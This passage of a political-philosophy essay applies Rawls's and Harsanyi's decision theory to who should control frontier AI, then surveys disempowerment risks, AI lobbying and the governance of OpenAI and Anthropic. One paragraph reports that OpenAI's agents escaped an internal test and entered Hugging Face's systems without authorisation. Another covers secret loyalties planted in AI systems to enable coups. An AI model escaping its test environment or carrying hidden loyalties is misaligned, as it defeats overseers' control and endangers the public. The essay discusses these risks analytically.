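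According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, caution makes sense in the original position because the parties cannot choose again. A later parliament can usually repeal a law about AI, such as one that lets a company's directors set the price of a writing assistant. But a law that let them control the police and the election system might be as final as an agreement in the original position.

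### Four ways of controlling AI

Suppose delegates to a constitutional convention are considering four arrangements for controlling frontier AI. One firm could control it, or one state agency could. Several bodies, such as a developer, a regulator and an elected panel, could share control and check each other. Under unrestricted diffusion, anyone could copy and run the systems.

The table gives invented scores for the prospects of the least advantaged, using an index whose weights the delegates have already settled. A score of 4 means a poor but bearable life, and a score of 0 or less means a life that nobody could willingly accept.

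| Arrangement | Controllers are benign | Controllers are self-serving | Controllers lose control of the system | Worst outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9.2 |
| One state | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8.35 |
| Several bodies that check each other | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6.75 |
| Unrestricted diffusion | 8 | 6 | −2 | −2 | 7.4 |

Parties using the maximin rule would choose the arrangement with several bodies, because its worst outcome is 4 and every other arrangement has a worst outcome of 0 or less. If the probability is 0.9 that the controllers are benign and 0.05 for each of the other two circumstances, one firm has the highest expected value of the four arrangements, at 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.2, and several bodies have the lowest.

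Using the same probabilities for every arrangement is unrealistic. When Rawls explained the maximin rule, he assumed that the circumstances did not depend on the person's choice, but who controls AI may well affect how the controllers behave. Suppose the chance of self-serving controllers is 0.3 under one firm or one state, because nobody can stop them, and the chance of losing control is 0.2 under diffusion, because so many people run the systems. In each case the chance of benign controllers falls correspondingly. The expected values become 6.7 for one firm, 6.1 for one state and 5.9 for diffusion, while the value for several bodies stays at 6.75. A delegate who considers only expected value would then narrowly prefer the several bodies too.

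If the firm promised the residents generous payments, its score in the table with benign controllers might rise from 10 to 15, and its expected value to 13.7. But self-serving controllers would stop paying, so its worst outcome would still be 0 and the promise would not improve its standing under the maximin rule.

Payments that the controllers could not stop would be worth much more. If they raised the score with self-serving controllers from 0 to 6 under both the firm and the state, the worst outcome would be 4 under the firm and 5 under the state, so parties following the maximin rule would choose the state. Even extremely cautious people could then accept money in place of control, provided the money kept coming when the controllers turned against them.

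### How the answer depends on facts

The score of 4 for several bodies assumes that they would handle an accident about as well as one firm would. If they quarrelled while the system spread to other computers, the score might be −1. The worst outcomes would then be 0 for one firm, 0 for one state, −1 for several bodies and −2 for diffusion. Under the maximin rule, one firm and one state would tie for first place, and the case for sharing control would disappear even if the delegates' attitude to risk stayed the same.

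The strains of commitment would not support it either. Rawls said that this consideration does not matter when all the possible choices carry similar risks, and in the altered table every arrangement can lead to a life that nobody could willingly accept.

How well several bodies handle an accident depends partly on their voting rule. Suppose each of three bodies has a one in ten chance of failing to act on a genuine alarm. If all three must agree to shut the system down, the shutdown fails about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single controller. If any one of them can shut it down, the shutdown fails only when all three miss the alarm, about one time in a thousand. The real failure rate under this second rule would probably be higher, since the three bodies might all rely on the same faulty safety test. The rule would also cause more needless shutdowns, and patients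 might be waiting for the system's results. A constitution could require the bodies to agree before releasing a system but let any one of them stop it, which would keep much of the protection against self-serving controllers without making accidents harder to contain.

Rawls accepted that principles of justice could depend on facts, provided the parties relied only on what was true and sufficiently general. He thought they needed general knowledge of economics and psychology to choose at all. They can therefore consider people's tendency to favour themselves when nobody can stop them. How quickly a regulator and an elected panel could agree to shut down a particular AI system is too specific, so it should influence a country's laws and perhaps its constitution, but not its principles of justice.

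One of Rawls's factual assumptions may also fail. Critics objected that under the difference principle, a billion dollars for the rich might be just or unjust depending on whether the poorest gained or lost a penny. Rawls answered that such cases would not arise in practice, because equal liberty, fair opportunity and a competitive economy would keep large inequalities from lasting. But the company in the imaginary country has no competitors, so its directors might become enormously powerful while everyone else gains very little.

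He also warned that the parties are "much more in the dark than illustrations by numerical tables suggest". They cannot list all the possible circumstances, let alone score them. A real convention on AI would know more than the parties do, but it might still overlook the circumstance that mattered most. For example, a system might remain under the control of honest people who misunderstood what it was doing.

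### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi objected that the maximin rule leads to absurd decisions. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that she can take only by flying there the next day. The plane might crash, and death is worse than a dull job, so the maximin rule requires her to stay in New York however safe the plane is and however much she wants to go. Harsanyi added that the rule would also forbid anyone from ever crossing a street.

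He granted that the maximin rule sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where maximising expected utility would give much the same advice. Rawls's own illustration fits this claim. The worst results of its three decisions are a loss of 700 dollars, a loss of 800 dollars and a gain of 500 dollars, so the rule selects the third. If the three circumstances in the example are equally likely, the third decision also has the highest average gain, about 633 dollars compared with 433 for each of the others, so a person would not need to be especially cautious to choose it.

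Harsanyi published his own version of the original position before Rawls did. In it, a person choosing between two societies assumes she has an equal chance of being anyone in each, and picks the one with the higher expected utility. In a society of *n* people, her chance of being each person is 1/*n*, so her expected utility is the average utility. Suppose that in a country of 40 million, one arrangement for AI would give 39 million people a utility of 10 and the other million a utility of 2, while a second arrangement would give everyone 9. She would choose the first, because its average is 9.8, while the difference principle, applied to the same scores, would select the second.

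His equal chances are a delegate's chances of being each person, whereas the probabilities in the table of four arrangements are for what the controllers do. To apply his theory to that table, the delegates would need scores for everyone, not only for the least advantaged.

Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose a person can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if she loses. If he chooses the first, he acts as if she has at least an even chance of winning. By the same reasoning, someone who follows the maximin rule acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. A delegate who uses the rule to choose the several bodies acts as if the firm's directors were bound to be self-serving. Harsanyi would reasonably ask what she knows about them that justifies this assumption.

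### Replies to Harsanyi

Rawls himself gave an example in which the maximin rule goes wrong. Suppose one option pays either nothing or 1,000 dollars, and another pays either a tenth of a cent or one dollar. The rule selects the second, which is silly. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the choice looks different if the chooser will die without that tenth of a cent. It also compares the original position to buying insurance for a car or a house, which can be sensible even for people who aren't timid. Harsanyi's jobs example therefore shows that the rule is bad general advice, but not that it is bad where the three conditions hold.

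Another reply, from Rawls, is that the parties should be able to justify their choice to their descendants, who could complain if someone had gambled with their rights using probabilities based on no evidence. Harsanyi answered that everyone except the worst-off could complain if an ancestor had given the worst-off too much priority. With AI, a woman in prison could object that her grandparents had trusted one firm. A man dying of a disease that the firm would have cured could object that his grandparents had been too cautious, and his objection does not seem weaker merely because he is not the least advantaged.

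Rawls's deeper objection was that the sum Harsanyi's chooser calculates doesn't reflect any one person's aims. A person usually works out her expected utility by judging every outcome by her own aims, but Harsanyi's chooser judges each outcome by the aims of whoever would be living it, so the sum mixes the aims of forty million people. Rawls thought this treated the parties as having no fixed interests, whereas his parties care above all about being free to form and revise their aims.

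This difference matters for the neighbour and the contented resident. In Harsanyi's calculation, being the resident is a good prospect, since she is happy with her cheque and does not miss having a say. The prospect would improve further if the directors' system persuaded everyone else to feel as she does. Rawls's parties would not count that as a gain, because they want to protect their ability to decide for themselves what to be content with.

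Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake about rational choice. Rawls modelled autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's assumption that each party has an equal chance of being anyone expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. If this is right, a better theory of probability will not settle who should control AI.

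Parties could also choose a rule between the two extremes. *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* (Chung, 2022) describes the philosopher Lara Buchak's 2017 proposal that parties who dislike risk should give extra weight to worse outcomes. The principle they choose would then count everyone's well-being, but count it for more when people are relatively badly off. Rawls had noticed that if the parties were risk-averse enough, average utility and the difference principle might recommend nearly the same economic policies.

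A simple rule, cruder than Buchak's, gives some weight to each arrangement's worst outcome and the rest to its expected value. Applied to the original table, this rule favours one firm until the worst outcome gets about 38 per cent of the weight, and the several bodies beyond that. A delegate could therefore favour sharing control without acting as if disaster were certain, though she would have to be much more cautious than people are about most decisions.

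Chung tries to avoid the dispute over decision rules by appealing to dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every circumstance and better in some, so any rational person should prefer it. Chung models the economies that utilitarianism and Rawls's two principles would produce, and finds that everyone has higher well-being under utilitarianism when people's productive abilities differ enough. In the table of four arrangements, however, none dominates another. Control by one firm is better than control by several bodies if the controllers are benign and worse if they are self-serving, so the delegates must still decide how much risk to accept.

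Even where the maximin argument works, it supports some of Rawls's principles more strongly than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Rawls used it mainly for the first principle and fair equality of opportunity. It does not work against a rival that already guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunity and a social minimum, because the worst outcome under that rival is tolerable. In his preface to the revised edition, Rawls wrote that the case for the difference principle is less evident and depends on a more delicate balance of considerations.

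The original position most strongly supports the political liberty view. People behind the veil would have good reason to refuse any payment for giving up control of AI that could be used to take away their votes or freedom. Once the constitution had secured both, they would have no similar reason to refuse payment for having no say over the release of AI drawing tools. Ordinary arguments about income and authority would have to settle that question.

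### What people choose in experiments

In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer put real people behind something like a veil of ignorance. They asked small groups to agree on a rule for distributing income before the members learned which income each would receive. The groups could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average while either guaranteeing a minimum or limiting the gap between top and bottom. Most chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, and very few chose to maximise the lowest income.

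This result resembles what Rawls called a mixed conception, which keeps equal liberty and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility. It gives some support to the income view, since people who accept a guaranteed minimum might accept concentrated control over AI on the same terms. But the students were dividing only money in an experiment that lasted an afternoon, so none of them risked spending years under somebody else's decisions.

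A more recent paper, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle to govern an AI assistant. Some knew their position in the group when they chose, and others did not. The studies used both a written description of the situation and a game. Two of the studies followed plans registered in advance.

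According to You On AI Field Guide's *Weidinger PNAS Study*, participants behind the veil clearly preferred principles under which the assistant helped the worst-off first. Neither their politics nor their attitudes to risk adequately explained the choice, which seemed to come from a greater concern with fairness. This fits Rawls's claim that a person can favour the worst-off without being risk-averse. Participants also chose again once they knew how the assistant would affect them, when some had a selfish reason to change their minds. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their original choice. If that holds for larger stakes, rules that people adopt behind a veil may be easier for the losers to live with, as Rawls's argument about the strains of commitment requires.

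The researchers did not claim to have settled how AI should be governed, and in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* they describe the work as a proof of concept. They told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, that they had studied AI only as an assistant in a harvesting task, where participants had to decide how to distribute its help. Someone could want an assistant that helps the worst-off first without caring who programs it.

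In a sense, the participants already had the authority the neighbour wants, because they were choosing how an AI system would behave. The studies measured how they used it, but not what they would have given up to keep it.

A small change to the harvesting task could measure this. Before learning their positions, group members could choose between ten dollars each, with one randomly chosen member instructing the assistant, and eight dollars each, with everyone voting on the instructions. In some groups the member in charge could reduce the others' payments, and in the rest the payments would be fixed. If people gave up two dollars for a vote only when their payments were at risk, they would be protecting their income, which the income view can easily explain. Giving up two dollars even when the payments were fixed would show that they valued having a say for its own sake.

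## Whether people with income but no control can keep their income

Even very cautious people behind the veil of ignorance could accept money in place of control over AI, provided those who control AI could not stop the payments. Defenders of the income view therefore need to show that the payments would continue when recipients have no say over AI and employers no longer need their labour. Critics doubt that the payments would last under those conditions.

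### How the payments could end

Suppose the nine directors in the imaginary country want a quarter of the residents' money for new data centres and announce that the yearly payment will fall to 75,000 dollars. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons to think the residents could not stop them. People influence companies and governments partly through deliberate acts such as voting, but also because companies and governments need their work and cooperation. AI could weaken that influence step by step:

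1. Workers in an ordinary economy can strike. If AI systems do most of the work, the directors lose little when people stop working.
2. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. If it lives on taxes from AI profits, it has more reason to please the company.
3. The residents can still elect a parliament that promises to restore the payment. But the company can pay for campaigns, and both voters and ministers may rely on its system for information.
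4. If AI systems have replaced the police and answer to the directors, they might ignore parliament's orders and break up the residents' protests.

The first two steps follow almost directly from the description of the country, but the last two don't, because the residents still vote and the courts are honest. However, the residents now need both elections and enforcement to work. If each works 90 per cent of the time, together they protect the payment 81 per cent of the time. If the residents could also strike, and strikes succeeded half the time when elections or enforcement failed, the directors would cut the payment about 10 per cent of the time instead of 19.

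These invented figures treat the failures as independent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the failures reinforce each other, since a company can use its wealth to change laws and public opinion, and then use the new laws to become wealthier.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People keep considerable wealth, perhaps through a basic income, but lose their part in economic decisions, which is nearly the situation in the imaginary country. In absolute disempowerment, the more extreme outcome, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues allow that incomes might last, but they would still count the milder outcome as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they chose. The neighbour could make much the same complaint even if his payment never fell.

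### What supports the predictions

Most of *Gradual Disempowerment* is reasoning about incentives. Its figures show how much currently depends on human work and spending. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. The figures don't show what a government would do if it stopped needing that labour, so the paper relies on history for that, including Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people because they needed taxes and soldiers.

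Even if Tilly is right, governments that stop needing people may not take back the rights they granted. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking the vote away from young men. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the government still needed those men's taxes. Every large country still needs its people as workers, soldiers or both, so there has been no direct test.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while employers still needed half the workforce, people could strike. This is a good objection to a confident forecast, but it matters less for the imaginary country, where AI systems already do most of the work.

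A small group might also end the payments suddenly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how advanced AI could help a few people seize power. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, or someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems. Senior people in a company or government could also keep exclusive access to systems with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking.

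It is well established that people who seize power need others to cooperate. The claim that AI could replace this cooperation is a prediction, and some recent evidence complicates it. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. Leaders who cannot keep AI agents inside a test may also struggle to make them reliably loyal, though this would give the residents little reassurance.

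Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing frontier systems among several parties, and having governments buy critical systems from independent suppliers. These remedies all change who can inspect or use the systems. A defender of the income view who takes coups seriously therefore has a reason to limit the directors' control, even if the only aim is to protect the payments.

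### States that live on oil

The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get much of their revenue from resources such as oil instead of from taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them to show that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. He suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

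Comparing countries in this way can mislead, because some were autocratic before they found oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy in the 1970s, when many governments took over production from foreign companies and received far more of the revenue. If they are right, the harm depends a good deal on who receives the money. A government that owned its country's only AI company would resemble those oil states more closely than one that taxed several private developers.

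However, these studies measure democracy, whereas the income view depends on whether payments last. On this point, the oil states are better evidence for the income view than against it. Kuwait and Qatar have given their citizens public jobs, cheap energy and free health care for decades, although ordinary citizens have had little control over the oil. Rulers there have used the money partly to keep people loyal, so the payments may have lasted because the rulers wanted citizens to accept having little power.

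Oil states are still not a very reassuring example. A government can keep paying its citizens while changing who counts as a citizen. In 2024, the emir of Kuwait suspended the elected parliament, and the government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. Rulers of oil states also rely on human soldiers and police, many of whom have relatives living on the same benefits. A ruler with an automated police force would have less to fear from cutting those benefits.

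### Whose preferences governments follow

Voting may protect people less than it seems to. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared American policy with the preferences of average citizens, economic elites and organised interest groups on 1,779 issues. It estimated each group's influence while holding the others' preferences constant, and found that elites and business groups had substantial independent influence while average citizens had little or none. Average citizens can have little influence even though earlier research found that federal policy agrees with the majority about two-thirds of the time, because rich citizens may want the same policies, such as a new highway.

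Gilens and Page called their test tentative and their measures far from perfect. Bashir (2015) argued that the method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. In 2017, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that middle-income and rich Americans disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals in the same data, and that the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those. The overall pattern across studies is less stark than Gilens and Page's main finding. In *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies, which together suggested that political outcomes match the preferences of the rich better, though the results varied considerably.

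This research applies only indirectly to the nine directors, who earn the same as everyone else and would have no advantage from personal wealth. The finding about business groups is more relevant, since a company can spend its own money on politics.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs campaigned over AI in the United States in 2026. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First wanted stricter rules and had money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First says it spent over $63 million.

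Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz also contributed 116 million dollars during the elections, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave 50 million. Rawls hoped to limit this kind of spending by protecting the fair value of the political liberties.

The spending had mixed effects. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal election records to trace $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went to one contest in New York, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, was running for Congress. Bores lost, although NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

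Opposition to the industry then grew, and two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Sledge found that, as of a week before the vote, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many had safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how little such a record can mean, using the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake claimed success in about 92 per cent of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Gilens and Page likewise warned against inferring influence from how often a lobby gets its way, since a group may choose its positions partly by what it expects to succeed.

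Successful candidates did not always adopt their backers' views either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. The advertisements often relied on issues other than AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements may help a candidate win without changing anyone's mind about AI.

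Spending can still gain access to lawmakers, and NDTV Profit notes that blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. This helps recipients if their payments continue until Congress votes to end them. But if Congress has to renew the payments every year, a company can end them just by blocking the renewal.

Companies also lobby between elections. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about 7.5 million dollars lobbying the federal government from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Infobae puts the total in their filings at 5.79 million and attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent 5.9 million in the same quarter. POGO notes that some of these companies favour more oversight,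 so they are not all lobbying for the same result.

The two networks together spent about 117 million dollars, roughly one sixty-thousandth of the 7 trillion dollars in stock that Senator Sanders's bill would transfer to the public. Companies trying to defeat that bill could justify spending far more. The 2026 elections show that voters can turn against the AI industry despite its spending, but the economy still needed those voters' labour, and the companies had much less to lose than they would in a vote on half their stock.

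### Payments that have lasted

Public pensions have lasted for generations, even though most retired people cannot strike. The United States has paid monthly Social Security benefits since 1940, although the law protects them only weakly. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that workers have no accrued property right to future benefits, which Congress may change. Pensioners' votes and younger people's expectation of growing old have probably protected the benefits better than the law has. Pensions are therefore good evidence that payments can last when recipients have no bargaining power at work, but not that they can last when recipients also lack political power.

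Foreign aid is closer to a test of the second claim, since the recipients cannot vote in the country that pays and usually have little economic leverage over it. The United States founded its aid agency, USAID, in 1961 and funded it for more than sixty years, out of both generosity and strategic interest. In March 2025, seven weeks after a new president took office, the government announced that it had cancelled 83 per cent of the agency's programmes, and the recipients had almost no means of resisting.

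Since 1982, Alaska has paid eligible residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on mineral revenues, whether or not they work. Voters created the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution to set aside at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues. In 1999, about 83 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on the government. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to 1,022 dollars, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but the dividend depends on the legislature and the governor. So the payment has lasted, but its amount has not been secure, even though Alaskans can vote.

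A payment can also last a long time despite a considerable risk of ending. If it had a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, it would have about a 41 per cent chance of surviving for 44 years. A young adult who needed it for the next fifty years would have only about a 36 per cent chance of keeping it throughout.

Norway's oil fund supports the government's budget rather than paying individuals. A fiscal rule ties spending from the fund to its expected real return, now estimated at 3 per cent a year. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, which probably made it easier to save the money and agree on rules for spending it. A country that wanted to share AI income might also do better to set up its fund before the controllers of AI became very powerful. But Norwegians can vote out the politicians who manage the money, so their fund is an example of people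 keeping an income they control.

### Competition among developers

Competition among developers would give the residents some protection they lack in the imaginary country, because a government can more easily tax a developer that resists if it can switch to another supplier. Competing developers' donors may also oppose each other in politics. Two super PAC networks, both with donors from leading AI developers, spent heavily against each other in the Bores race, and a sole developer would have had no such rival.

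Companies that disagree about safety rules may still agree that taxes on AI profits should be low. Infobae reports that OpenAI talked with the government about antitrust protections for competitors that share information. Sharing information about dangerous systems could prevent accidents, but overly broad protections might also help companies oppose a tax together.

Competition can also reduce the payments, because the price cuts Koppelman expected would leave less profit for the government to tax. A resident might then receive a smaller cheque but pay less for medicine and legal advice. Lower prices give residents some protection against a hostile parliament or board, since neither can end them just by stopping the cheques. However, prices stay low only as long as the competition lasts.

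### Secure payments and the neighbour's complaint

A defender of the income view can accept these risks and ask for stronger guarantees. A constitution could require the payments to continue unless a large majority voted to end them, and independent trustees could hold the fund's assets in several countries. The residents would then have some control over the payments but none over which requests the AI systems refuse. These guarantees would be a serious answer to the worry about security if someone could enforce them against the directors.

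If the courts and police depended on the directors' AI systems, enforcing people's right to their income would also require some control over AI. Defenders of the income view would then have to recommend sharing that much control.

Secure payments would not settle whether the directors' control is justified. Suppose the residents' money had arrived on time for two hundred years and the directors had no way to touch it. The neighbour could no longer argue that he needs a say to protect his income, but he could still object that nine people set the standards for bail without his consent. If the payments instead stopped next year, the contented resident would have trusted the directors too much, but she might still have been right that secure payments would justify their control.

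The record of pensions, oil states and elections is therefore evidence about how reliably people would be compensated, but it cannot show whether reliable compensation would be just. On the index view, a greater risk of losing the payments lowers people's expected income, which leaves less to weigh against their lack of authority. On the political liberty view, the directors' control of the courts would remain equally unjust even after two hundred years of payments.

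## How existing and proposed arrangements fare under the four views

In the imaginary country, nobody outside the company can remove the nine directors. Real developers answer to foundations, trusts, holders of special classes of shares and regulators, so it is harder to tell who has final authority. To apply the four views, we need to know who makes the decisions about AI, who can remove those people, who may compete for their positions, and who receives the income.

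### OpenAI

OpenAI Group, which runs the business, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also owns 26 per cent of the stock. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a separate class of share would keep the Foundation in control of the board even if it sold that entire stake.

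OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, but the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

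It is harder to say who can remove the people at the top. The Group's board can dismiss Altman, and the Foundation's board can dismiss the Group's directors. But Transformer noted in 2025 that the two boards were virtually identical, so directors would mostly be supervising themselves. The boards have since become slightly more separate. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, observes the Group's meetings without a vote.

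Critics also dispute how exclusive the Foundation's power is. Transformer reports that only the Foundation can appoint and remove the Group's directors, whereas Not For Private Gain's *November update* says the Foundation's right to remove them is not exclusive. If someone else removed a director, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the prerogative to dismiss him, but employees and investors had enough power to reverse the decision, even though they held no office that entitled them to do so. This happened under an earlier structure, so it doesn't prove that the present Foundation would fail in the same way. It does show that the formal right to remove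 a chief executive may matter less than employees' willingness to keep working for him.

The public has no part in choosing the Foundation's board. The public's closest link to OpenAI's decisions is through the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained the committee's power to halt releases as a condition of the restructuring.

As for income, The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* identifies Microsoft as the largest outside beneficiary. The Foundation's share is meant for charitable purposes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation gave about 41 million dollars in grants in 2025, or about 12 cents for each of 340 million Americans. The comparison is a little harsh, because the Foundation completed the restructuring only that October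 and cannot easily spend stock in an unlisted company. If it paid out 5 per cent of its holdings every year, the sum would be about 25 dollars per American, though nobody would have a right to either amount.

### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control between a trust and its founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing that November, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold a single special share through their own company, which gives them 50.1 per cent of the general vote and lets them elect the remaining directors. Neither the founders' share nor the trust's carries a right to income, and the trustees cannot sell the trust's share. The trust's position is therefore authority and not wealth by the test of exchange value.

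The trust's majority is less secure than it looks. It directly elects three of the seven directors, and the shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding most of the shareholder votes. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an edited version of an Associated Press story, reports that the trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director. The founders will probably control this committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes that Anthropic used an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it. If the committee withheld its consent, the trust would have to find a nominee acceptable to the founders.

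The founders could also get rid of the trust. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), which reprints NPR's reporting, reports that this would require the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Requiring all seven founders to agree gives the trust some protection, since any one of them could block its removal.

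On ordinary shareholder questions, the founders don't need to be unanimous. Each has one vote on how to use their special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four founders can outvote every other shareholder.

Anthropic acknowledges that the trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and decide themselves whether to renew them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and that he had not seen a rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

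Shareholders receive the income, apart from what Anthropic and its founders give away. The company has pledged 5 per cent of its stock, and the founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. At the 1.5 trillion dollar valuation expected before the listing, the company's pledge would be worth 75 billion dollars. NPR put the stake of each of the seven founders at more than 20 billion, so their promise would add at least 112 billion. If a fund of that combined size paid out 5 per cent a year to Americans, each would receive about 27 dollars a year, but nobody has promised them the money.

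### Companies under founder or shareholder control

A more conventional developer has no foundation or trust above its board. Shareholders own the profits and elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. If every share has one vote and no owner dominates, a chief executive who disappoints investors can lose her job. A tenant whose rent strike her AI system will not help organise has much less power over her, unless he persuades the investors to care.

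Founders often avoid even this risk by keeping shares with extra votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each, while the public buys shares with one. If all of a founder's shares have ten votes and everyone else's have one, a founder who owns a fraction *x* of the stock has a majority when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, which happens once *x* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9 per cent. The other shareholders could own nine tenths of the company and still be unable to remove the founder.

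*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's founders to both men. The comparison is fair for general shareholder votes. The main difference is the trust, which gives people with no financial stake some authority to remove directors but gives the public none.

### Checks from outside the company

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise keeps the same authority over its systems. Illinois SB 315 also relies on audits. An auditor can discover that a developer has ignored its own safety rules, which is valuable to voters and legislators. But the developer still decides what happens next unless someone else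 has authority to act on the findings.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, require the developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission therefore has partial control over release and access in Europe, though it can't order a developer to release a model or choose the developer's next training run.

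National governments nominate the European commissioners, and the elected European Parliament approves them as a body and can dismiss them all by a two-thirds vote. A Spanish citizen receives no income from this arrangement, but she has a remote influence over who makes the Commission's decisions about AI, which is more than she has over the board of an American company.

### Proposed arrangements

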